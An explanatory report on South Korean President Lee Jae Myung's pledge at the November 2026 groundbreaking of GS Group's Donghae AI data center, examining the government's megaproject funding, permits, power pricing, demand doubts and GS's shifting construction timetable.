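# President Lee Jae Myung's AI pledge and the groundbreaking of GS Group's Donghae data center, November 2026

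## What happened in Donghae on 28 November 2026?

On Saturday, 28 November 2026, South Korean President Lee Jae Myung attended the groundbreaking ceremony for an AI data center campus in Donghae, a port city on the country's east coast. The conglomerate GS Group is developing the campus, which has a planned capacity of 2.4 gigawatts. Lee pledged at the ceremony that the government would "mobilize all its capabilities" to make South Korea a leading country in AI, according to *Lee vows all-out efforts to lead AI race at data center groundbreaking* (2026), a Yonhap news agency report carried by The Korea Times. The campus is part of the three megaprojects, a national investment program in chips, AI data centers and physical AI (robots and other machines that AI controls) that Lee announced on 29 June. The program's total cost is 1,558 trillion won, according to Theresia's *Mega-project plan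 envisions Korea as 'super-gap' industrial power* (2026) on the presidential website.

### AI data centers and the units that measure them

An AI data center is a building full of specialized processors that train and run AI models, together with its power and cooling equipment. Most of the processors are graphics processing units (GPUs). Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images on screens, which requires many small calculations at the same time, and AI models require the same kind of work. Training a model means adjusting billions of numerical settings by repeatedly multiplying large tables of numbers, and each answer to a user requires more multiplication. A GPU also needs fast memory chips beside it to supply the numbers. South Korean companies make most of the world's memory chips, so data centers at home and abroad add to demand for one of the country's main exports.

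Nearly all the electricity a processor uses becomes heat. A large data center therefore needs heavy equipment to supply power and more equipment to remove heat, usually with moving air, water or another liquid.

Operators state the size of such a site in units of power. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. Power is a rate, like speed, and the energy a site consumes is its power multiplied by the time it runs. A constant load of 1 GW uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) in a year (8,760 hours). *GS, 1.2GW AI 데이터센터 착공…허태수 “글로벌 AI 허브로”* (송, 2026), the Busan Ilbo's report on the ceremony, notes that the International Energy Agency puts the consumption of all the world's data centers at 485 TWh in 2025 and expects 945 TWh in 2030. Those totals equal average loads of about 55 GW and 108 GW.

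### Lee, GS Group and Gangwon

Lee took office in June 2025, after the Constitutional Court removed President Yoon Suk Yeol for declaring martial law in December 2024. Lee belongs to the Democratic Party and was previously a lawyer, a mayor and the governor of Gyeonggi, the province around Seoul. In June 2026, he looked back on his first year and said his government had "set sail amid a national crisis" (Lee, 2026, *Opening Remarks by President Lee Jae Myung at the Press Conference*).

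On 20 June 2025, within weeks of taking office, Lee attended the launch of an AI data center in the southeastern city of Ulsan and called it a first step toward making South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers, according to Asia Business Daily's *President Lee*. That September, at the National AI Strategy Committee's inauguration, he called the top-three goal a "core survival strategy", as translated in Financial News' *President Lee* (2025).

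GS Group split from the LG conglomerate in the mid-2000s. Its businesses include oil refining, energy, construction and retail (장, 2026, *GS, 30조원 AI 인프라 사업 본궤도⋯허태수 "글로벌 허브 도약 출발점"*, iNews24). South Koreans know the GS name from filling stations, apartment blocks and convenience stores. Data centers are a new line for the group. On 11 June 2026 it set up a separate company, GS AI Infrastructure, to develop them.

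Gangwon is a mountainous province in northeastern South Korea, bordering North Korea. Its mines supplied much of the coal that heated homes and ran factories while the country industrialized, and its limestone went into cement. The government began closing the less productive coal mines in 1989, and the mining towns shrank. Donghae lies on the Gangwon coast between the cities of Gangneung and Samcheok. The government created it in 1980 by merging the town of Mukho, a fishing harbor that also shipped coal, with Bukpyeong, a town to its south. The city's economy has relied on its ports, cement, fishing, power generation and summer visitors. Donghae, which means "East Sea", is also the Korean name for the sea it faces, which most foreign maps label the Sea of Japan. Koreans travel to this coast to watch the sun rise over the sea, and both main speakers on 28 November drew on this in their speeches.

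### The ceremony

The guests met on the building plot in the Bukpyeong No. 2 General Industrial Complex. The Pressian reporter 배 (2026), in *전국 첫 기가와트급 '동해 GS AI데이터센터' 착공*, reported about 270 guests, including local residents and representatives of three universities in the province, Kangwon National, Hallym and Catholic Kwandong. 배 followed the province's account and named Gangwon Province as the host, while 송 followed the company's and named GS.

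GS Group's chairman, Huh Tae-soo, attended with the heads of several subsidiaries, including Do Hyun-soo of GS AI Infrastructure and Huh Yoon-hong of GS Engineering & Construction, the builder. The head of GS Donghae Electric Power, the group's generating company in the city, also came. Bae Kyung-hoon, deputy prime minister and minister of science and ICT, and Ha Jung-woo, vice chair of the National AI Strategy Committee, represented the national government. Governor Woo Sang-ho and Donghae's mayor, Lee Jeong-hak, were also there.

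Lawmakers from both main parties attended. The Electronic Times article *李, '亞 최대' GS 동해 AIDC 착공식 참석…“강원, AI 핵심 거점 도약”* (최, 2026) lists Heo Young of the governing Democratic Party and Lee Chul-gyu of the conservative People Power Party, the main opposition. Lee Chul-gyu's constituency includes Donghae. Song Ki-heon, who represents part of the Gangwon city of Wonju, attended as chair of the National Assembly's science and communications committee.

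Work began that day on the 1.2 GW first phase, which is half of the planned campus and is due to be fully operational in 2029, as Korea Pro's *South Korea seeks to turn AI data center investment into new export* (2026) also reported. *AI 데이터센터 메가프로젝트 시동… GS, 1.2GW 동해센터 첫삽* (박, 2026), in the Electronic Times, reported the science ministry's announcement that the data center is the first of the gigawatt-class AI data centers in the three megaprojects to start construction.

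The first document Governor Woo signed on taking office set up a task force for AI data centers. Woo told the press that the groundbreaking resulted from that decision and from the full administrative effort of the province and its municipalities. Woo hopes to use Donghae as a model to attract data centers to Chuncheon, Wonju, Gangneung and Samcheok, and to make Gangwon a special zone for the industry. Neither goal is part of the GS project.

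After the speeches, Lee and Huh toured exhibition booths inside the complex. LS Electric showed power supply equipment, LG Electronics showed cooling systems, and Elice Group showed AI servers. LG's staff said the company now made all the parts of its cooling equipment in South Korea and had cut the equipment's water use to zero. *李대통령, 동해 AIDC 착공식서 전폭 지원 약속*, by another Pressian reporter, 이 (2026), quotes Lee as asking, "Cut water use to zero?" The exchange was about LG's product and did not establish how GS will cool the campus. 배's article says GS may later consider cooling with seawater. Lee then drove up the coast to Gangneung and talked with people at the Jumunjin dried-fish market.

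### Lee's speech

Lee began with rivalry between states, calling the AI race "a silent war at the national level" in the English reports' translation. The Korean for "silent war" is a stock phrase for commercial and technological rivalry that literally means a war without the sound of gunfire. "Silent" is a fair shortening, though it suggests secrecy, which the Korean does not. "At the national level" is weaker than the original, in which the nations themselves fight.

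Lee went on to say that a country a single step late will remain a pursuer forever, while a country a single step ahead will change the game and enjoy unlimited opportunities. Lee had drawn much the same contrast in September 2025, when asking the strategy committee whether to become a "chaser". The claim is too strong as a description of how industries develop. Samsung began making memory chips in the 1980s, years behind American and Japanese firms, and led the world market within about a decade. But the argument for haste matches what Lee had been saying all month. Lee visited a Samsung Electronics construction site in Asan on 12 November and the site of SK Group's AI data center in Ulsan on 21 November. The message in Ulsan was that "speed is life", 김 (2026) reported for iNews24 in *李, 울산 SK 데이터센터 찾아 "세계 AI 경쟁, 속도가 생명"*. Lee also warned there that skilled workers for advanced plants were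 already scarce and that more data centers would worsen the shortage of construction labor.

Lee made the pledge in one sentence. In Yonhap's English, the government will mobilize all its capabilities so that South Korea becomes "a leading country that sets global standards and charts the way forward". This matches the Korean quoted in *李대통령 "AI 경쟁, 총성 없는 전쟁⋯정부 모든 역량 동원"* (장, 2026) almost word for word. However, the Korean sentence, as quoted in Newspim's *이 대통령 "AI 세계 기준 세우는 선도국 도약…모든 역량 동원"* (김, 2026), opens with "in this competition", which ties the promise to the race Lee had just described. The first line of the English article also refers to "all government resources", while Lee's word, *yeongnyang*, means capability or competence. "Resources" can sound like a promise of money, but Lee's sentence contains no sum.

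Lee also expressed hope that the project would soon attract investment from foreign and multinational firms, The Korea Times reported. A week earlier, Lee had expressed the same hope for the Ulsan project, using the Korean image of water poured into a pump to get it started. No such investment had yet come to Donghae. GS has signed agreements with LS Electric, POSCO, LG Uplus and Honeywell Technologies, but their role is to supply equipment or help with design and operation, not to invest their own money.

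In a passage written for the local audience, Lee said that Gangwon's sweat and resources had formed the backbone of South Korea's industrialization, and that the province would now make a new leap and become a key base leading the AI industry. He was acknowledging the history of a province that sent its coal elsewhere and then lost most of its mines. His forecast depends on whether companies and skilled jobs gather around the data center, since a building that only houses processors can serve users anywhere. Lee seemed aware of this. He called for private investment on this scale to produce local growth and jobs, and promised support for small local firms, neighborhood shops and the industries that equip data centers, such as power, cooling and air conditioning. He also praised Gangwon and Donghae for completing the main permits in three months and predicted "a huge turning point" at which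 companies, the region and its young talent would grow together.

Lee compared the data center to the sun rising from the East Sea, saying that the sun lights up the country's present and the data center will light up its future as a leading nation in AI.

### Huh's welcome speech

GS chairman Huh Tae-soo also referred to the sunrise. He said that people now visit Donghae to see it, and that in future they should also come to see where the AI industry is going. He wanted the site to become a model of AI infrastructure that develops together with its region, and said GS would build a "world-class" data center there as the starting point for South Korea's rise to a global hub.

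Huh promised the region jobs, openings for local companies and a future that its young people could dream of. Reports of the speech include no figures for these promises. GS separately estimates that phase one will need about 70,000 workers, counted cumulatively over the construction period, and about 1,000 people, directly and indirectly, once the site is running. A cumulative count can include the same person many times, so the 70,000 figure doesn't show how many people will be working in Donghae on a given day.

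GS and the city have formed a council to discuss local hiring and business. After residents raised the matter, GS also rerouted an underground power line to avoid the area of Bukpyeong's traditional market, which is held every five days. According to Bae, local workers are to fill a minimum share of certain construction jobs, including guards, cleaners and skilled trades. The article does not give the share.

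### The headline figures

GS plans a campus of 2.4 GW in all. The presidential office calls it "Asia's largest AI infrastructure facility", while Yonhap's own text in The Korea Herald's *Lee attends groundbreaking ceremony for major AI data center in Gangwon* (2026) calls it "one of Asia's largest". How it compares depends on what the 2.4 GW measures and on what rivals are building. The first 100 MW is due in the second quarter of 2028 and the rest of phase one by 2029, but it is unclear how firm those dates are and what backing phase two has. A campus this large also needs a source of electricity and lines to carry it. GS estimates that the buildings and their equipment will cost about 30 trillion won, and that the total with GPUs and memory will be up to 120 trillion won, or about $90 billion. The largest open question about the money is who will pay the other 90 trillion won and who will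 use the machines it buys.

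## What does the president's pledge commit the government to?

Lee's sentence in Donghae names no sum, sets no deadline and lists no measures, so by itself it commits the government to nothing that anyone could later check. A South Korean president also cannot deliver most of such a promise alone. The National Assembly votes on the budget and passes the laws, and provinces and cities issue many of the permits that a data center needs. Lee had used similar wording on 29 June, when he presented the three megaprojects and promised to "mobilize all government capacities" so that "bold corporate investments" would bear fruit, in Theresia's English translation. The June version is more informative because it makes clear that companies are to invest and the government is to help them. The government's actual commitments are in the budget, one new law and a few projects of its own.

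### The three megaprojects

Lee announced the program at Cheong Wa Dae, the presidential office in Seoul, with the chairmen of Samsung Electronics and SK Group beside him. The program totals 1,558 trillion won, almost twice the national budget for 2027. More than half, 800 trillion won, is for four memory chip factories in Honam, the southwestern region around Gwangju. Honam would become the country's second chip-making base after the capital region. Yeongnam, the southeastern region that includes Busan, Daegu and Ulsan, is to specialize in materials, components and equipment.

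The government wants South Korea to lead the world in physical AI by 2030. It promises public spending and regulatory sandboxes, which are temporary exemptions that let companies test products under lighter rules. The AI data centers account for 550 trillion won, from companies including SK, GS and Naver, which runs the country's main search engine. After the Honam factories and the data centers, 208 trillion won remains for everything else.

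Theresia describes the program as public-private investment but does not divide the total between the two. Most of it is clearly private. Theresia attributes the whole 550 trillion won for data centers to companies, and the country's memory chip makers are private too. Jun (2026) reports in *Gov't bets big on AI, chips for 2027 budget to compete* that the government proposed 21.3 trillion won in public spending on the megaprojects for 2027, which is 1.4% of the program's total. Ten years of spending at that rate would come to about a seventh of the total.

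Theresia's English also uses the past tense "invested" for the data center money, but the companies had only announced it. GS did not start building until five months later.

### From 2 GW to 18.4 GW

Under the data center program, companies are to build 8.4 GW of capacity outside the capital region and start running it in 2029, then add 10 GW by 2035, according to the Pressian article *수요 불분명 '3대 메가' 데이터센터, 35년까지 9배 확장?* (손, 2026). The government hopes to attract more than 1,000 trillion won of private investment for the full 18.4 GW, according to *AI 데이터센터 전용요금제 '감감무소식'…1원 차이에 연 87억6000만원* (서, 2026).

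South Korea had at least 325 working data centers in 2024, with a combined capacity that 손 puts at just over 2 GW. The article's headline describes a ninefold expansion, but the 18.4 GW would all be new, which would bring the country to about ten times its 2024 capacity. If the new sites ran at full load all year, they would use 161 TWh, a third of what the International Energy Agency counted for all the world's data centers in 2025. Actual consumption would be lower, since no site runs at full load all the time.

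The spending figures are roughly consistent. The 2035 target comes to about 54 trillion won per gigawatt, the first stage to about 65 trillion, and GS's figure for Donghae to 50 trillion. GS's figure includes processors and memory, so the national totals probably do too. If so, they are forecasts of what companies and their customers might spend on machines, most of which do not exist yet. Donghae's phase one is less than 7% of the 18.4 GW.

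### What the 2027 budget pays for

The government's firmest commitment is the 21.3 trillion won (about $16 billion) in the 2027 budget. That is 97.2% more than in 2026, according to Jun. In his budget speech on 2 November, Lee said the money was for "AI and the three megaprojects", as translated in Stan's *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’* (2026), so it covers chips, robots and other AI work as well as data centers. The published summaries do not separate them. Budget Minister Park Hong-geun said the money would pay for physical AI demonstrations (2.6 trillion won), power, water and industrial complexes. A special account will support chip makers.

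The science ministry, which runs data center policy, labeled only 795.6 billion won of its own proposal as megaproject spending, up from 298.1 billion in 2026. The data center part of this pays for Korean versions of key technologies, a test site, and packages of equipment and software for export (서, 2026, *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*). It helps companies that supply data centers but does not pay for GS's buildings or processors. In June, a ministry official said the ministry was "actively reviewing" financial support for AI data centers in the 2027 budget (Han, 2026, *Future Survival at Stake… GS Holdings Joins Naver in All-Out Effort*), but the published plans contain only research money and public infrastructure, with no construction subsidy.

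The National Assembly passed the budget on 2 December, four days after the groundbreaking, by 181 votes to 34 with 36 abstentions. Lawmakers cut 6.2 trillion won from the government's proposal and added 10.3 trillion, for a total of 825 trillion, according to 조 (2026) in *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안…여야 '자평' 속 혁신당 '밀실 심사'*. The 21.3 trillion won figure comes from the proposal, so the final amount may differ. The final research and development budget is 39.4 trillion won, including 4 trillion for AI, and one of its stated aims is to turn AI data centers into a national strategic industry, according to 정 (2026) in *내년 정부 연구개발(R&D) 예산, 39조4000억 확정*.

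The parties fought hardest over the new Future Response Fund of about 162 trillion won. The fund draws mainly on extra tax revenue from the chip boom, and the government wants to use it for AI, other advanced industries, young people and the regions. The People Power Party argued that the fund would weaken the Assembly's control over spending and reduce transfers to local governments, and that the state should repay debt first. Under the compromise described in *내년 예산 '극적 합의'…여야, '미래대응기금 벽' 어떻게 넘었나* (조, 2026), the government may change 20% of the fund's spending plan without a vote, instead of 30%, and may use spare money to repay bonds. The parties also cut the fund's 2027 spending from 45.4 trillion won to 39 trillion.

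The compromise limits what Lee can mobilize without asking the Assembly. The fund also depends on the chip makers' profits. Memory prices have fallen sharply several times, and another fall would reduce the tax revenue just when companies had less to invest.

### The special act, power prices and tax

South Korea promulgated a special law to promote AI data centers on 9 June 2026, but it was not yet in force when Lee spoke in Donghae. The law makes the science ministry the single point of contact for permits, which the ministry will process together and within time limits, according to *과기정통부, 'AI 데이터센터 특별법' 하위법령 마련 박차…“AI 3강 도약* (강, 2026). The law also exempts AI data centers outside the capital region from the grid impact assessment if they are below a certain size.

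The act takes effect in March 2027, and in September the ministry was still holding public discussions on the implementing rules, according to the technology news site ZDNet Korea. Officials were then considering capping the exemption at 100 MW, the Electronic Times reported. Phase one in Donghae is twelve times that size. On 20 November, the government announced a separate fast track through the grid review for the largest projects, according to Edaily's *AI데이터센터 전력평가 '급행열차' 탄다…GW급도 우선 처리* (2026).

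Gangwon and Donghae finished the main permits in three months under the existing rules, without the act's permit system, with local officials who wanted the project. The act may matter more where officials are slower or less willing, and for later stages of the Donghae campus.

The government has also promised a special electricity price for AI data centers. It announced the plan on 29 June and said again on 4 August that the price would start by the end of the year. By 29 September it had not published the size of the discount, the sites that would qualify or a date for a public hearing, according to 서's article on the tariff. Data centers currently pay the "general" rate that applies to shops and offices rather than the industrial rate. The general rate rose by 35% between 2021 and the end of 2025, to 172.99 won per kilowatt-hour. For a site that draws a constant 1 GW, a discount of 10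 won per kilowatt-hour would cut the annual bill by 87.6 billion won.

Cho Kyung-tae, a People Power Party lawmaker, called talk of attracting big technology companies an illusion without a clear plan for power use and prices. He does not oppose the expansion, but he wants the government to set a competitive power price soon because foreign companies compare power costs across Asia before choosing a site.

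Less is publicly known about tax relief. Lee's pledge in Donghae did not mention tax, but he had promised "bold tax incentives" in Ulsan in June 2025. That summer the finance ministry proposed adding AI to the national strategic technologies, a list of fields in which large companies can deduct 15% of qualifying investment from their tax bills. If all of the 30 trillion won for Donghae's buildings and their equipment qualified, the deduction would be 4.5 trillion won, far more than the science ministry's megaproject budget for 2027. How much would qualify depends on the detailed rules.

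### Processors for public use

The government also plans to buy its own computing capacity. The science ministry's proposal for 2027 includes 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 Vera Rubin-class processors, the newest generation from the American company NVIDIA. They are meant for a Korean AI model that can compete with the world's best. Another 800 billion won would pay for training data and 25 billion won for specialists. The three items total about 4.7 trillion won, which matches the figure for frontier AI that accompanied Lee's budget speech.

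The government's purchase of 10,000 processors is expensive but small compared with the megaprojects. Naver plans a 200 MW data center for roughly 100,000 Vera Rubin processors, according to NVIDIA's *At AI Summit, South Korea Outlines Its AI Future*. At that ratio, the government's processors would need about 20 MW, a sixtieth of the power for phase one in Donghae.

The National AI Computing Center is the state's main AI building project. Work began on 3 August 2026 in Haenam, a county at the southwestern tip of the mainland. The center will hold 15,000 AI processors by 2028 and cost more than 2 trillion won between 2026 and 2030, according to Han (2026), in *South Korea Joins the Global GPU War*. The article's English version mistakenly calls the processors "wafers", which are the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips. In June, Han had put the cost at 2.5 trillion won.

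A joint company of public and private partners will build and run the center. Samsung SDS, the Samsung group's information technology company, leads the consortium, which also includes Naver Cloud, Kakao, KT and the regional government. Korean companies and research institutions will rent the processors, and some can start in 2027, using machines in an existing Samsung SDS data center. Part of the site will be used to test Korean-designed AI chips, which the government wants as an alternative to foreign ones.

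The center has a confirmed power supply of 40 MW, less than half of the first 100 MW block in Donghae. It can relieve a shortage among universities and young companies, but it adds almost nothing to the 18.4 GW, which depends on private companies and the customers they find.

### What followed from Ulsan and San Francisco

On 20 June 2025, Lee compared the AI data center in Ulsan to the Gyeongbu Expressway, the road between Seoul and Busan that came to symbolize the country's industrialization. He promised an "expressway of the AI era", with tax incentives, lighter regulation and a national network of computing sites, according to Asia Business Daily. SK Group and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, had agreed to build the 100 MW center.

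After Lee's promise, the partners broke ground on 29 August 2025 and planned to start operating in phases by late 2027, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK Group breaks ground on AI-only data center in Ulsan* (2025). However, the promise did not bring the investment to Ulsan, because SK's chairman, Chey Tae-won, had proposed the project in June 2024 and reached an agreement with Amazon in March 2025, three months before Lee became president. SK forecasts more than 78,000 jobs and 25 trillion won of economic benefits over 30 years. The site was still under construction when Lee returned in November 2026, so there is no operating record to compare with the forecast.

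The public spending promised in 2025 has grown faster than planned. The science ministry expected that year to spend 16.1 trillion won on AI over five years, but it proposed 9.4 trillion for 2027 alone. The ministry also planned to secure 50,000 advanced processors. The 10,000 in the 2027 budget and the 15,000 in Haenam would supply half of them, in addition to any it had already bought.

Lee appeared at an AI summit in San Francisco on 24 July 2026 with the heads of NVIDIA, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip company Broadcom. He presented a "San Francisco AI Declaration", in which he compared AI to the discovery of fire. NVIDIA describes the investment he outlined as "multitrillion-dollar". The three megaprojects total about $1.2 trillion at November's exchange rate.

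Around the summit, SK and NVIDIA set out plans for a partnership worth more than $500 billion to build AI infrastructure. Naver, NVIDIA and the investment firm Brookfield said they would expand Naver's data center in Sejong, a city south of Seoul, to 200 MW. Both announcements extended plans from June, and Naver was already aiming for 200 MW by 2028, as Han reported on 30 June. This account comes from NVIDIA, which also sells the processors. The documents describe plans, and how much of the $500 billion is real won't be clear until there are signed orders and finished buildings.

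Similarly, in Donghae, GS had set up its data center company more than two weeks before Lee presented the megaprojects. In each case, companies had already made the main decision, and Lee's appearance gave it publicity and official backing. That backing is useful, especially for permits and power lines, but the whole investment did not result from the pledge.

### The government's case

Lee's first argument is national competitiveness. Korean companies that lack processors at home must rent them abroad, on terms that foreign companies and governments can change. The government also wants "sovereign AI", meaning models that Koreans control and train on Korean data. This is a good argument for some domestic capacity, and the shortage that Haenam is meant to relieve supports it, but it is weaker for 18.4 GW because the projects that serve sovereign AI most directly need tens of megawatts. Han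 also notes that processors alone do not make a country competitive, because companies still have to build good models and services with them.

The case for regional balance has better support, at least on location. The first 8.4 GW is to be built outside the capital region, and Ulsan, Haenam and Donghae are all far from Seoul. The presidential office calls the Donghae campus the first megaproject in Gangwon and a "key driver of new growth", according to Prokerala's *Lee vows all-out efforts to lead global AI race* (2026).

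The evidence on jobs is less encouraging. 손 looked at the US state of Virginia, which has 14% of the world's data center capacity. A 2024 report to the state legislature counted 74,000 jobs between 2021 and 2023, 59,000 of them in construction. Data centers directly employed about 4,400 people. The Brookings Institution, an American research organization, found that data centers create local jobs, but that simple estimates can overstate the effect threefold by ignoring growth that would have happened anyway. Chip factories employ far more people, so the megaprojects are more likely to bring lasting jobs to Honam than to Gangwon.

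The government's third argument is that South Korea can export computing capacity ("compute"). A foreign company can rent processors in South Korea over the internet, and its payments bring in money from abroad much as chip sales do. Korea Pro presented the Donghae groundbreaking in these terms. Naver wants to sell processors along with its experience running data centers, including to customers in Southeast Asia. Amazon's investment in Ulsan shows that at least one large foreign company will put money into a Korean site.

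The gain to the country would be smaller than the rental income. Processors and memory make up three quarters of Donghae's headline cost, and the most sought-after processors are NVIDIA's, so much of the rent would pay for imports. Foreign tenants may also prefer the chips they already use, making it harder for the government to prioritize Korean ones. Korea Pro notes that Washington is examining government support for exports, so cheap electricity for data centers that serve foreign customers could also create a diplomatic risk.

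### The dispute over demand

Kim Byung-kwon, who heads the Green Transition Institute, a South Korean research group, does not believe domestic demand will grow nearly fast enough to fill the new sites. He said SK and GS do not own the processors needed to run data centers of this size, and probably intend to lease the sites to big foreign technology companies.

The 18.4 GW target is about 4,600 times the power that the government's planned AI chatbot would need in 2027. The science ministry plans to offer the chatbot free to every citizen and has budgeted 250 billion won for it that year. Gong Jin-ho, a ministry official, said the money would rent about 2,000 processors, enough for about 10 million users a day. At 2 kilowatts per processor, roughly the ratio in Naver's plan, they would need 4 MW.

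The comparison has limits because a chatbot uses relatively little computing. Training a model or running AI agents for hours on a task takes much more, and Korean factories may come to use AI in ways that nobody has measured. Naver expects its needs to rise quickly as it adds AI to its search service. Still, domestic use would have to grow enormously within nine years to fill the sites, and the government's published case includes no forecast showing how it would.

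Applications for grid connections don't settle the matter either. *AIDC '알박기' 막아야”…전력계통평가 신청 물량 93%가 데이터센터* (최, 2026) reported that data centers made up 93% of the capacity in applications for grid impact assessments. But it found no rule to stop a developer from obtaining permits and then leaving the site empty. Developers have a reason to claim good sites early, even if they have no customers.

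Under both Kim's prediction and the government's export plan, foreign companies would rent most of the new capacity. The government sees this as a source of export income and a way to gain a place in the world's AI industry. Critics see South Korea supplying the land and electricity while foreign companies get most of the benefit. Foreign demand is a more plausible way to fill 18.4 GW than domestic demand, because the International Energy Agency expects the world market to almost double by 2030. But other countries are competing for the same customers, and leases would be much better evidence of demand than forecasts. Ulsan has Amazon, but GS has not named a tenant for Donghae.

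## What is GS building, and by when?

GS has started building 100 MW of the Donghae campus, about 4% of the planned 2.4 GW. It has a plot in mind for another 600 MW, but when it described the project on the day of the groundbreaking, it gave no exact location for the remaining 1.7 GW.

### Land and phases

The campus has two phases of 1.2 GW each, though GS has not defined what those gigawatts measure. In phase one, GS plans to put 700 MW on about 80,000 pyeong (roughly 264,000 square meters) of the Bukpyeong No. 2 General Industrial Complex, where the ceremony took place, and 500 MW on "additional land", as 장 reported. GS will split the Bukpyeong plot into three zones, according to Voltgrid News' *GS Breaks Ground on 1.2 GW Donghae AI Data Center* (2026), which draws on Korean press reports.

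In its account, GS does not say where the additional land is or whether the group owns it. In mid-September, GS was still working on the site and the permits, according to *정유·발전 넘어 AI로···GS, 15조 데이터센터 승부수* (김, 2026). The 500 MW is less certain than the 700 MW until GS names a plot, although both are part of the phase that Lee and Huh launched.

The land figures have also changed since July, when w.media's *Gangwon and GS sign agreement for 2.4 GW AI data center campus* (2026) reported that the whole 2.4 GW would fit on a plot of 231,000 square meters. By November, GS was describing a slightly larger plot that would hold only 700 MW. The July figure may have covered only the first piece of land, or the designers may have found that they needed more room.

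The November figures work out to about 380 square meters per megawatt. w.media's *SGC Energy to build 300 MW AI data center in South Korea* (2026) reports that SGC Energy, another Korean power company, plans 300 MW on nearly 115,000 square meters in the western port of Gunsan, which is almost exactly the same ratio. At this density, GS would need about 190,000 square meters for the 500 MW and another 450,000 for phase two, together nearly two and a half times the plot in Bukpyeong. Taller buildings would need less land, but GS still has to find or announce a good deal more.

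### From a new company to a building permit

GS AI Infrastructure, which GS set up on 11 June, is a subsidiary of the group's holding company. Its head office is in Seoul's Gangnam district, according to *GS Donghae AI Data Center*, an entry in the industry directory Data Center Map. The company has not yet finished a data center and will rely on its sister companies. GS Engineering & Construction (GS E&C) is to contribute design and construction work, and the oil refiner GS Caltex is to provide its liquid cooling technology, 장 reported.

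GS has also proposed a campus in Dangjin, on the west coast, next to a gas-fired power plant the group owns, according to Baxtel, another industry directory. Its target date is 2030, so GS could finish phase two in Donghae and open the Dangjin campus in the same year.

GS signed an agreement with Gangwon Province and the city of Donghae on 6 July, a week after Lee presented the megaprojects. Governor Woo said that "companies focus on investment while the province takes responsibility for administration", in w.media's translation. The province promised to speed up permits and arrange water and electricity. The agreement was a memorandum of understanding, which normally records intentions, so GS could ordinarily build less or build later without breaking a contract.

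배 lists three approvals that followed. GS had to pass the grid impact assessment, the official review of large new electricity users. The authorities also changed the industrial complex's management plan, which in South Korea determines which kinds of business may occupy which plots. A complex laid out for factories may need such a change before a data center can move in. The last approval was the building permit.

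On 29 September Governor Woo toured the site with the mayor and the heads of several GS companies. Woo spoke of a large company coming to an "empty" plot, and the province expected to finish the permits by October and start construction within the year, according to 함 (2026), in *우상호, 강원 ‘120조 메가프로젝트’ 동해 AI데이터센터 현장 점검..연내 착공 확인*. The project met both dates, as the city issued the building permit in October and the groundbreaking took place on 28 November. In between, on 20 November, GS presented its stage-by-stage building plan at a residents' briefing, Newspim reported.

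That building permit covers the first 100 MW. Voltgrid News, citing the Seoul Economic Daily, reports that construction has begun on this portion, which also has its power permit. The permits reported so far therefore cover a twelfth of phase one. The three-month approval that Lee praised is weak evidence of how quickly the next 1.1 GW will be approved, because it will put a much larger demand on the grid.

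The headline that GS has "broken ground on 1.2 GW" describes the ceremony, which was for all of phase one, but GS is building only the first block. Developers often obtain permits for a large campus in stages, so this gap is not in itself a sign of trouble.

### The timetable has moved by a year

Between July and November, the target date for each phase slipped by about a year.

| Part of the campus | Land | Permits reported | Date in July 2026 | Date in November 2026 |
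|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block, 100 MW | Bukpyeong complex | Building and power | No separate date | First half of 2028 |
| Next 600 MW of phase one | Bukpyeong complex | None | 2028 | 2029 |
| Last 500 MW of phase one | "Additional land" | None | 2028 | 2029 |
| Phase two, 1.2 GW | No plot named | None | 2029 | 2030 |

The phase-one date given in July was probably the end of 2028, since Baxtel's *GS AI Infra* entry for Donghae gives December 2028. Baxtel and Data Center Map still list the July timetable, so readers may find it presented as current.

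The change became public in the autumn. On 15 September, 김 still wrote in Newsway that GS would complete all 1.2 GW by 2028. By the ceremony on 28 November, GS had adopted the later dates. GS did not explain the change in its account that day, and the news reports gave 2029 as the planned date without mentioning that it had been 2028.

The original date may have slipped because it was never realistic. A start in late November 2026 would have left 25 months to build 1.2 GW, and GS still lacked some permits and, apparently, some of the land. The delay does not disrupt the national program, whose first stage is also due to start running in 2029, because GS had promised an earlier date than the government needed.

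The 2030 date for phase two has the weakest sourcing. It comes from the Seoul Economic Daily by way of Voltgrid News, and Edaily also mentions 2030 in connection with the government's plans for the site. GS's description of the project, as 장 relays it, gives a cost for phase two but no date. To meet the 2030 date, GS would have to open as much capacity in one year as it does between the groundbreaking and the end of 2029.

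### What the suppliers have signed

GS's agreements with LS Electric, POSCO, LG Uplus and Honeywell Technologies are memoranda of understanding, like the one with the province and the city. A memorandum usually comes before a contract. The two sides agree to work together, then negotiate prices, quantities and delivery dates, and either can normally withdraw if the talks fail. Some clauses, such as confidentiality, may be binding from the start. A very detailed memorandum can create further obligations, because courts consider the wording as well as the title, but the reports of GS's agreements mention no prices or quantities.

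The best documented of the four agreements is with LS Electric, which makes transformers, switchgear and other power equipment. Its chairman, Koo Ja-kyun, and Huh Yoon-hong of GS E&C signed it in Seoul on 10 August, according to *GS건설, LS일렉과 AI 데이터센터 '직류배전' 협약* (김, 2026). LS Electric is to supply the main power equipment on time for data centers that GS E&C is building or planning. The agreement therefore covers GS E&C's data center business in general, which already includes projects in Goyang and Paju, near Seoul, and reserves nothing specifically for Donghae.

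The words "on time" matter most in that promise because buyers in many countries have recently waited two years or more for large transformers, and GS wants to finish its first block within 19 months of the groundbreaking. A place in LS Electric's production schedule could affect the opening date more than the speed of the concrete work, and GS would need a firm order to secure that place.

POSCO, the country's largest steelmaker, wants data centers to become a new market for its steel. According to a Newsway summary that accompanies 유 (2026), *GS그룹, 동해에 120조원 규모 AI 인프라 착공···1.2GW 데이터센터 첫 삽*, POSCO joins GS's projects early so that the designers can choose suitable steel before they fix the plans. One POSCO product is a steel sheet that blocks electromagnetic waves, which could protect equipment and may also help GS answer residents who worry about electromagnetic fields.

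LG Uplus, a telecommunications company, already runs data centers and is developing another in Paju. The Korea Times (2026) reported in June that customers had signed contracts for all of the first building there. LG Uplus wants to manage processors, power and cooling as a single service. Its experience would be valuable to GS AI Infrastructure, which has never operated a data center, but a memorandum with GS does not make LG Uplus a tenant. Honeywell is best known for industrial automation and control systems for large buildings, and GS has given few details of Honeywell's role in Donghae.

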